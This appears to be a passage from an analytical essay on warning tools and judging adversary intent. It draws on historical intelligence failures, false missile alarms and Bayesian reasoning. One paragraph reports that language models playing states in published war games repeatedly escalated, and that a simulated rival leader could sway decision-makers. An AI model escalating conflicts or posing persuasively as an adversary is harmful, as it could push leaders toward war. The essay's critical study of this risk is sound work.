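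The actor may be deceiving observers. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge a state's intentions from its domestic character or its behaviour. In a shorter version of the argument, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he points out that states planning an attack try to look peaceful so that their victims relax, while peaceful states may try to look aggressive to deter attackers, so the same show of force could come from either. Radar operators face decoys too, but a government can say almost anything, while physics limits what a decoy can imitate.

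Finally, the actor may change its plan in response to what the tool's user does. If the user orders a ship to turn or mobilises reserves, that action may make an earlier estimate of the actor's intent wrong.

If these premises are right, intent should be forecast for a stated period and under stated conditions. It can still be known to some degree. Meteorologists give useful probabilities of rain, and spies sometimes steal an order that gives a date and place. But a stolen plan may prove only that someone has worked out how to attack, not that anyone has decided to do so.

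### How much behaviour reveals

Rosato takes about the most pessimistic view of whether states can know each other's intentions. He argues that even in open democracies, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals helps little, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating a rival. Weapons are a poor guide because great powers need a mixture of them for many tasks, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree which were offensive. Intentions also change when new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. He concludes that China and the United States are destined for intense competition if China's rise continues.

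Rosato is writing about plans for the "medium to long term", however, while a warning tool usually covers the next ten minutes or the next fortnight. Leaders seldom change in a fortnight, so his point about changing leaders mostly does not apply. An army's weapons may be ambiguous evidence of its intent, but before invading it has to bring fuel, ammunition and bridges forward, and somebody may see this. Secrecy and deception remain serious problems even over short periods.

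Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Andrew Kydd had earlier turned the main objection into a formal model based on costly signals, which are actions that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to take. In the model, two players meet twice, usually for smaller stakes the first time, and each chooses whether to cooperate. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, and a hostile player prefers exploitation. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and are exploited, but only the hostile type also gives up a gain by cooperating. There should therefore be some level of first-round stakes at which benign players will risk cooperating and hostile ones will not, however little the two players trusted each other at first.

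Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. The experimenters told players that their partner had a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of being benign, and varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, a partner's cooperation multiplied the odds that he was benign by less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and by between 5 and 6 at the highest.

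Signals carry information, and costlier ones carry more. But when players began with low trust, pairs in which both players were benign still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where signalling should work best. Presidents have more to lose by trusting wrongly than students playing for a dollar, so there is little reason to expect them to be less suspicious.

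Robert Jervis described several habits behind such suspicion in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new evidence to what they already believe. They tend to see an adversary as more unified and deliberate than it is, so a local commander's blunder looks like a move ordered from the capital. They also assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious to the other side, so if it arms itself, they conclude that it is planning aggression because they think it has nothing to fear.

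Leaders and intelligence agencies also look at different evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they could count. Leaders gave more weight to vivid information, above all their own impressions of the people they met, and sometimes ignored costly signals. According to Global Policy's *Book Review* of her later book on the same cases, Jimmy Carter had personally asked Leonid Brezhnev to stop intervening in Africa, and he took the invasion of Afghanistan as a betrayal. Members of his administration disregarded intelligence assessments because they did not find the analysts' indicators useful.

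Leaders' personal impressions of an adversary have a mixed record. They helped Neville Chamberlain hold on to a false view of Hitler, but also helped Ronald Reagan notice that Mikhail Gorbachev was different from his predecessors. If software estimates intent from military inventories, as intelligence agencies tend to do, a leader with a strong personal impression of the other side might ignore it.

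### Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had been watching both armies gather for days. The war killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. An official inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, found that military intelligence had received plenty of warning signs and had explained them away. Analysts thought the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and the Syrian one was defensive.

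These judgements rested on what Israelis came to call "the conception", the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel and disrupt the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Israelis had once been right about Egypt's intent, and the commission accepted that they had based this part of the assumption on good information. But Egypt's intent changed. In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had, and he replaced his war minister, who disagreed.

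On 5 October, the day before the attack, military intelligence issued a review that listed the Egyptian preparations in detail and acknowledged that they looked like preparations for an offensive. It concluded that the probability of an Egyptian attack was low, because the analysts believed Egypt had not changed its assessment of the balance of forces. A hurried reader would have gone straight to that conclusion, which depended almost entirely on an old belief about Sadat and hardly at all on the pages of observations above it.

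The analysts had some excuse. They had also called war unlikely that spring, when the Israeli army prepared at great expense for an attack that did not come. Egypt also hid its plan from its own men. Most of its soldiers learned only on the morning of 6 October that their exercise was cover for a real attack, so intercepting their earlier conversations could not have revealed the order.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostage. The Israeli army's investigation, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall", but had treated it as an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities. They believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet so that it could govern Gaza. The army had prepared for raids through a handful of points in the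 border fence, but the attackers came through dozens.

During the night before the attack, Israeli officers received reports of several signs of unusual activity, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported in March 2025, after its own inquiry, that Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. Officers discussed the signs for hours, found a harmless explanation for each, and sent a small counter-terrorism team south in case of a limited raid.

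These were inquiries by institutions into their own failures, and in November 2025 a panel of former officers under the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's investigations inadequate. On the central point, the inquiries agree with the Agranat commission. In both 1973 and 2023, Israel had good evidence of preparations, but analysts discounted it because of a settled view of what the enemy wanted. In 2023 that view also distorted the estimate of capability, because officers who thought Hamas did not want a war had less reason to ask whether it could start one. A tool that displayed a single conclusion would have made this harder to notice. A more useful tool would have listed the assumptions behind "low probability" and when each was last checked.

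### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

American and British intelligence did much better before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In early December 2021 American officials told the Washington Post that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. For weeks afterwards they said publicly that they did not know whether Vladimir Putin had decided to use them. On 18 February Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. For over two months, the American government had reported Russia's plan and capability separately from whether Putin had decided to act, and it changed its judgment about his decision when it believed it had grounds to.

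French analysts saw much of the same build-up and doubted that an invasion would follow. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring Russia monstrous losses and that Putin had other options. They were right about the losses but wrongly assumed that Putin foresaw them too, much as the Israelis had assumed that Sadat would not fight without better aircraft.

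Some observations distinguished a bluff from an invasion better than others. Troops near a border are useful for both. In late January American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies for treating casualties close to Ukraine. Blood does not keep for long and intimidates people only if they learn about it, so it would be unusual to send it to an exercise. A determined bluffer could still send some and make sure that people noticed.

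The same American officials badly misjudged capability; many expected Kyiv to fall within days. Their warning was correct but did not stop the invasion. If it had persuaded Putin to send his troops home, critics would probably have cited it for years as a false alarm.

### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Their officers in Western capitals collected signs that a government was preparing to strike first, such as lights burning late in defence ministries and appeals for blood donors. In Moscow a KGB unit managed a computer model that scored Soviet strength against a fixed value of 100 for American strength. The KGB regarded a score of 60 as safe and anything below 40 as dangerous, and wanted the model to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first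 might be justified.

That number measured capability, so it was a warning of attack only if one assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. An American president's firm decision never to strike first would not have changed the score. The human half of the programme had a different fault. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said his colleagues sent Moscow alarming signs they did not themselves believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

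In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists the Soviet reactions that an American review later described: more reconnaissance flights than in any comparable period, air-defence brigades on alert, nuclear weapons being moved from storage to forward positions, and a halt to air traffic. The heightened readiness ended with the exercise. At the time, the CIA dismissed the air-defence alert as a standard response to an exercise.

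Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed the review in 1990. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent twelve years trying to obtain the review, published it and announced that the war scare "was real". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the board's conclusion that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018) added Soviet papers, including a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, spoke of the "real risk of the outbreak of war". It concluded from these papers that senior Soviet figures had, "to varying degrees", feared a Western first strike under cover of NATO's autumn exercises.

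Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. In War on the Rocks (2021), he lists writers who describe greater danger, including Fred Kaplan, who wrote that Soviet commanders had taken steps to retaliate, and Steve Blank, who blamed computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental war.

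The disagreement is partly about which claim is in dispute. Soviet leaders could have feared a Western attack in 1983 without coming close to ordering one of their own. The documents are fairly good evidence of the fear, but much weaker evidence that anyone was about to launch. Blank's claim about computers is especially doubtful if Miles is right, since an unfinished system can hardly have driven the decisions. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, asked whether the Soviet alarm was "huffing and puffing" or genuine worry, and found evidence for both.

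American intelligence agencies were also divided about what the Soviet alert meant. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan came to think that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet the Soviet leaders in person to find out. Forty years later, with archives open on both sides, careful scholars still disagree about it. A tool that gave only one interpretation of such an alert in real time would imply more certainty than these scholars have.

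### Whether software should interpret an adversary

CSET advises armed forces to use AI for narrow questions that suit it, to reserve problems "such as interpreting an adversary's intent" for human judgement, and to consider keeping AI out of some areas altogether. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful, arguing in the collection Erskine prepared that AI could help leaders exercise what they call security dilemma sensibility. This means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognising that one's own actions may have caused that fear. Software could search large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that human analysts might overlook, and so leave more room for restraint. In their example of Able Archer, a system used in November 1983 to assess how the exercise looked from Moscow might have led Reagan sooner to the idea he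 reached later.

Their evidence is theory and thought experiments about past crises, so nobody yet knows whether real leaders would listen to such a system. They also warn that leaders who rely on it too heavily may neglect personal diplomacy, because trust depends on human relationships that software cannot reproduce.

The case weakens further when software simulates the adversary. A language model asked to play a rival leader can describe a nuclear strike as fluently as a withdrawal, and a staff that reads the strike scenario every morning may begin to plan around it. If the staff then raise their alert level, the adversary may respond in ways that seem to confirm the simulation. Scholars have also written far more about crises that escalated than about crises that subsided, so a model has more escalation to learn from. In published war games, language models playing states have repeatedly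 escalated. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders trust vivid personal impressions, and a simulated opponent that answers questions in the first person would give such an impression to a leader who has never met the real one.

CSET is right that no tool should announce what an adversary intends. A complete ban on using AI to assess intent would be harder to defend, because human analysts also misread intentions, as they did in 1973 and 2023. Software could have reminded them that an exercise and an invasion look alike until late, or that nobody had rechecked an assumption about Sadat for a year. It is safer to use AI to find explanations that people have neglected, and evidence against the one they favour, while a person judges which is most likely.

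### Two reports on one exercise

Suppose a state moves 40,000 troops to within 50 kilometres of a neighbour's border for an exercise that it says will end on Friday. One tool reports "Hostility 72 out of 100, up from 58". The neighbour's defence minister cannot tell whether 72 is a probability, and if so, of what and over what period, or what would lower it. The score may also have risen because more troops arrived, which would happen in a large exercise too.

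Another tool gives the minister a short list.

| Possible intention | Would count in favour | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Train and go home | Units pack up on schedule; little live ammunition | Stocks far beyond what the exercise needs |
| Force a concession | Public demands with a deadline; troops moved in full view | Secrecy and no demands |
| Attack, already ordered | Blood and bridging equipment moved at night; engineers clear lanes through their own minefields | Units leave; reservists go home |
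| Attack only if the neighbour's government falls | Supplies stay near the border while most troops return to barracks | Supplies leave with the troops |
| Guard against an attack it fears | Trenches and new minefields; air defences moved forward | Defences dismantled along likely routes of advance |

The list helps analysts look for observations that separate the possibilities. As an invented example using only the first three, suppose past exercises of this kind suggest a 70% chance of training, 25% of pressure and 5% of attack. Suppose also that refrigerated blood would turn up near the border in 2% of training exercises, 10% of attempts at pressure and 60% of real attacks. If it does turn up, the chance of an attack rises from 5% to about 43%, and the chance of pressure rises from 25% to 36%. The arrival of another 5,000 troops, however, would barely change the chances if the original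 exercise plan included those troops.

A warship's crew could not read such a table with a missile inbound, but the minister has until Friday. She will want to know whether the troops will attack, and the list helps her staff answer that better than the score, which only shows that 72 is worse than 58. They can tell her that an attack looks unlikely so far, that they are watching the minefields and the blood supplies, and that she should ask again if the troops are still there on Saturday.

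## Evidence: how far an alarm should move the estimate

A defence minister watching a military exercise may have days to gather more evidence, but the officer on duty at a missile-warning centre has minutes. At first, he knows only that an alarm has sounded. How far the alarm should move his estimate of the probability of an attack depends on the sensor's error rate and on how often attacks happen.

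### A good sensor and a rare event

Suppose a warning system detects every missile attack and gives one false alarm a year. If it checks the sky once a minute, it makes one mistake in about 526,000 checks, so it is more than 99.999% accurate. If attacks come once in a thousand years, the system will give about 1,001 alarms over that time, of which one will be real. Despite the system's accuracy, any single alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being an attack.

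The same alarm deserves more attention in a crisis. If tension makes an attack a hundred times more likely, ten years at that level of tension would bring ten false alarms and one attack, so each alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real.

A second sensor might confirm 95% of real attacks and, by chance, 1% of the first sensor's false alarms. Its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 95, so Bayes' rule would turn odds of 1 to 10 (about 9%) into 9.5 to 1 (about 90%). This works only if the sensors are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one makes a false alarm in the other no more likely. If the same cause triggers false alarms in both, the second sensor would have agreed whether or not missiles were coming, and the chance of an attack stays at about 9%.

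| Situation | Odds before the second sensor | Likelihood ratio of what it reports | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, first alarm only | 1 to 1,000 | none yet | 0.1% |
| Peacetime, independent sensor agrees | 1 to 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| Crisis, first alarm only | 1 to 10 | none yet | 9% |
| Crisis, independent sensor agrees | 1 to 10 | 95 | 90% |
| Crisis, same cause fools both | 1 to 10 | 1 | 9% |
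| Crisis, one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 1 to 10 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Crisis, independent sensor sees nothing | 1 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The row with the occasional shared cause is probably the most realistic. Nine in ten false alarms still trigger only one sensor, but the chance of a real attack falls from 90% to 47% because the rare shared fault causes more than nine-tenths of the false confirmations. An engineer might test the two sensors for a year without seeing that fault.

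The weakest number here is the rate of one attack in a thousand years, which nobody can measure because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. If the true rate were one in a hundred years, a single alarm in the crisis would have a 50% chance of being real. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when more aircraft and missiles are moving and operators turn up the sensitivity. Ten false alarms a year instead of one would cut the original 9% chance to 1%. A tool should therefore show how much the new evidence multiplies the odds, which engineers can estimate from tests and past launches. It should show the starting rate separately, as an assumption the officer can change.

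### North America, 1979 and 1980

After a run of false alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the designers tried to make the sensors independent. Something hot on the ground may fool a satellite's heat sensor, but a radar would have nothing to track.

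Duty officers at four command posts confer whenever the sensors pick up something odd. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. At the invented rate of one attack in a thousand years, each had about a one in 100,000 chance of being one.

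Only four alarms in this period, with little in common in their causes, led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine. In November simulated data got into NORAD's computers. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected area where one might land was unusual. In June a computer chip failed. The March alarm was correct about the missiles, and only the Soviet Union's intentions were in doubt.

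The alarm on November 9 was the hardest to dismiss at a glance. Warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that ten interceptors took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and that officials stood down when satellite data had still not confirmed an attack after six minutes. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radar sites also detected nothing, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to doubt the warning from the start. In the table's terms, the officers started with peacetime odds and then found that the independent sensors' readings did not match the warning.

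All the sources cited here blame artificial data for the incident, but there is less evidence for the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, says only that test data entered the live system and that NORAD then built a separate site for testing software. NORAD's own review board spent four months on the incident, according to its report in the National Security Archive.

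The most famous part of the story is even less certain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, said that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. As Brzezinski prepared to wake the president, Odom rang again to say that it was a false alarm. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the version that Robert Gates, a former CIA director, heard from Brzezinski and repeated in his memoirs. In that version, Odom first reported 250 missiles, far fewer than the 1,400 on NORAD's screens. Notes that Odom made at the time, published in 2020, raise doubts that the call happened as described, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. Odom did once receive an early-morning call about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" and had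 made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

The best-documented alarm came on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed missiles from submarines.

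Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow any sequence an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already running.

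The faulty chip was in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending out, so they could not see the error. Three days later, they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. This set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

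The repairs made the evidence more independent. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack and let its staff see the outgoing traffic. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. For a time NORAD also ran on a backup computer with "completely different hardware and software", according to a 1980 document in the National Security Archive.

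Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, and that the people in the system had corrected the machines' errors. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that another false alert was possible, but that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The senators are persuasive about June 1980, when the data were so jumbled that they were recognizably false. They make a stronger point in asking whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. After two false alarms from a broken chip in a week, staff would have good reason to assume that a strange display was a third.

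### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were far worse than in 1979. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the Able Archer scare would follow within weeks. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

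He later gave several reasons. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This last reason is a judgement about likelihood ratios. If 1% of real attacks would open with so few missiles, and 90% of false alarms would show so few, then seeing five divides the odds of an attack by 90. Starting from the 9% in the crisis example, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.1%.

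The rule is less useful against other causes of error. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive attack because somebody had written the data to look like one, and an officer following Petrov's reasoning would have found it more alarming. The missing radar confirmation in Petrov's case was also weaker evidence than it sounds. Radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which takes several minutes for launches from American silos. Until then they would have shown nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the lack of detections had a likelihood ratio of 1. A display should distinguish "radar has detected nothing" from "radar could not have detected anything yet".

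The alarm proved false when the radars still detected nothing and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds. The basic event is credible because Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it publicly in the 1990s. But the account of what happened in the room comes mostly from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he put his confidence at the time at about fifty-fifty. He also said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

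The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes further than this evidence supports. His job was to report, and other people would have decided how to respond. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single system could have triggered a launch, a self-interested but plausible claim. It is perhaps fairer to say that he kept a false report from reaching frightened leaders who would have had very little time to question it.

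### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a multi-stage rocket climbing from an area where American submarines patrolled. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Here the sensors had correctly detected a rocket, and it did look something like a submarine-launched missile. The question was settled when the rocket was seen to be heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Norway's letter giving the site and purpose of the launch would have settled the question sooner, since such notices are common before research flights and would be very odd before a surprise attack.

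Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to consult his commanders. The launch and the lost notice are well established, but it is less clear how close Russia came to retaliating, because the most dramatic versions depend on Yeltsin's remarks and later retellings. Sceptics have noted that he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to look vigilant. Even if he did open the briefcase, a leader who consults his generals about an unexplained rocket is not yet close to ordering a launch.

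### Evidence that fits and evidence that discriminates

On the morning of 7 December 1941, a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The lieutenant who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. The radar reading fitted an attack very well, but it also fitted the expected bombers, so on its own it did little to show which was coming. Evidence is "diagnostic" between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. The size of the formation was diagnostic, because the Americans expected only about a dozen bombers, but nobody passed it on.

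Roberta Wohlstetter made this difficulty famous in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She called clues that pointed to the coming attack signals, and everything that pointed elsewhere noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and analysts had many signs of Japanese aggression. Most of these fitted an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union at least as well as one on Pearl Harbor, so the signals were hard to tell from the noise until after the attack. The army commander in Hawaii thought the warnings he received meant sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

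Ariel Levite objected in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that the Americans had hardly any signals about Pearl Harbor itself. Six months later, codebreakers did obtain specific information, and the navy used it to ambush the Japanese fleet at Midway. His objection is reasonable, and it applies to decision-support tools. If none of a thousand ambiguous reports is more likely before an attack than before an exercise, sorting them will not produce a warning, and someone has to collect an observation that better distinguishes the two.

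### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, built a method around diagnostic evidence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He compared weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. In his analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists all the reasonable explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, she asks how well it fits every explanation, and she drops items that fit them all equally. She ranks the explanations by how much evidence counts against each of them, checks which items the result depends on, and lists future events that would change her mind.

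The alarm of 3 June 1980 shows how it works. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Observation | Real attack | Stray exercise data | Fault in outgoing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's screen shows missiles | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Displays fed directly by the sensors are empty | Very unlikely | Likely | Expected |
| Numbers change with no sequence | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
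| Command posts see different attacks | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

The top row records the most frightening fact of the night, but only the other rows help distinguish between the three explanations.

Experiments have given the method little support, though it is sensible in principle. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) tested it on 24 people who had to explain an explosion aboard an American battleship. The method reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among those without experience as professional analysts. A later experiment (Whitesmith, 2019) found no significant effect on that bias or on the undue influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

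Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave fifty analysts a problem with a calculable right answer. Half had just trained in the method and used it, while the rest worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that the trained analysts skipped some steps, and that the method may have made their judgements less consistent. The two papers seem to describe the same fifty people, so they should count as one experiment.

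An invented puzzle lacks the politics and deception of a real crisis, and analysts with more practice might do better. Still, the method itself could plausibly explain the poor results, because the grid records whether evidence fits but has no obvious place for the base rate, and counting mismatches gives weak and strong ones the same weight. In the 2018 experiment, a calculation that software can easily do improved the estimates. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

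Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, object to the word "competing" in Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. They argue that the method encourages analysts to eliminate unlikely explanations, when an unlikely one may matter most because of its consequences. They want analysts to keep every explanation and divide the probability among them. The habit they criticise is real, since 200 of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates examined one possibility without explaining any alternatives. But they go too far in suggesting that bias towards a favourite is a problem only when analysts must pick one. Someone convinced that war is coming can misread a troop movement just as badly while assigning percentages. The most useful part of Heuer's method is probably the habit of comparing each item of evidence with every explanation. A tool could encourage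 this by showing a question beside each item about how often it would appear if the leading explanation were wrong.

### Many reports, one origin

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies had almost a hundred reports from a single informant about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The informant, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, had made the story up. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had based their main judgement about the laboratories largely on his reports.

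Suppose one such report would be twice as likely if the laboratories existed as if they did not. Ten independent reports like it would multiply the odds that they exist by 2^10, or about 1,000. Ten reports from one man who is either honest or lying would multiply the odds by only about 2, because after the first report he will keep telling the same story whether or not it is true. Software that adds up reports without tracing them to their sources will therefore give the most weight to whichever source reports most often.

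Language models make the mistake easier. An analyst who suspects that a rival is about to attack can ask for everything in the archive that supports the hunch, and the model may return several thousand items. That count is weak evidence, because a big enough archive contains thousands of items that agree with almost any hunch. The analyst needs to know how many items the model would have found if the hunch were wrong, and can get a rough idea by searching just as thoroughly for evidence of a harmless explanation. If that search also returns thousands, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Many of the items will also be copies or summaries of the same few originals, so the tool should group them by origin before counting them.

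### Misses, false alarms and warnings that work

Wohlstetter's noise and the senators' conference counts both result from the choice of how sensitive to make detection. Hart and Goldwater wrote that detection had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without burying staff in irrelevant information, and called the balance "a continuing problem". Suppose a crisis brings one attack in ten years, and the sensor catches 90% of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. Making it more sensitive might raise the detection rate to 99% and the false alarms to ten a year. Each alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real, down from 8%. The sensor would miss fewer attacks, but staff would soon stop believing it and might dismiss more real alarms.

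After a surprise attack, a government lowers the bar for warnings, and the false alarms that follow teach people to ignore them. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that this is one reason intelligence failures are inevitable. Other remedies have drawbacks too. If an official is assigned to argue against the consensus, the dissent can become a ritual that nobody listens to, and habitually assuming the worst is expensive and may provoke the other side. Betts also thought that failures came more often from leaders who did not accept a warning than from collectors who lacked information. A better sensor, or a second one that fails for different reasons, can still reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

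The accuracy of warnings is hard to measure because a warning that people heed may prevent the event it predicted. In June 1961 Iraq's leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed newly independent Kuwait, and British officials received reports that he might invade. Britain landed troops within days. No invasion came, and historians still dispute whether Qasim had planned one. If he had, the warning was correct, but it looks like a false alarm because no attack followed. If an agency issues ten warnings, five of them about attacks that are planned, and the response deters three of those attacks, the agency will appear to have been right only twice.

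Responding to an alarm can also make an attack more likely. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, points out that a precautionary deployment may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. A warning tool should therefore state what it assumes its user will do, as in "20% chance of attack this week if neither side moves more troops", and record what the user did next. Without that record, whoever next sets the tool's sensitivity will count a case like Kuwait in 1961 as a false alarm and lower the sensitivity.

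## Probability and confidence as two separate statements

Readers of a warning of a "20% chance of attack this week" cannot tell from the figure whether it came from a month of surveillance or from an analyst's general impression of the country. Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for a stated probability is, and it can be high or low whatever the probability.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), illustrate the distinction with an election. A political analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows that the race is even, or because she has never looked at the race and has no reason to favour either side. Equally sound estimates can also differ in size. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both follow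 from the known contents of the deck.

Suppose a tool gives each of two radar contacts a 50% chance of being hostile. The first estimate is based on a long track, an intercepted radio call and a record of similar flights, and this evidence is evenly balanced. The second is the software's default, because the tool has only a single echo from that contact. An officer who must act immediately has no reason to treat the contacts differently. If he has two minutes, he should look at the second contact, because almost anything he learns about it will change the estimate.

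### Three parts of confidence

American intelligence agencies have defined confidence by the number and quality of sources, gaps in knowledge and the potential for deception. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that nobody can put all of these on one scale, and that some matter only indirectly, since one decisive source can be enough. They divide confidence into three parts, each describing what they call second-order uncertainty, which is how an analyst spreads her belief over the possible probabilities. For example, she may think 40% and 80% are equally defensible.

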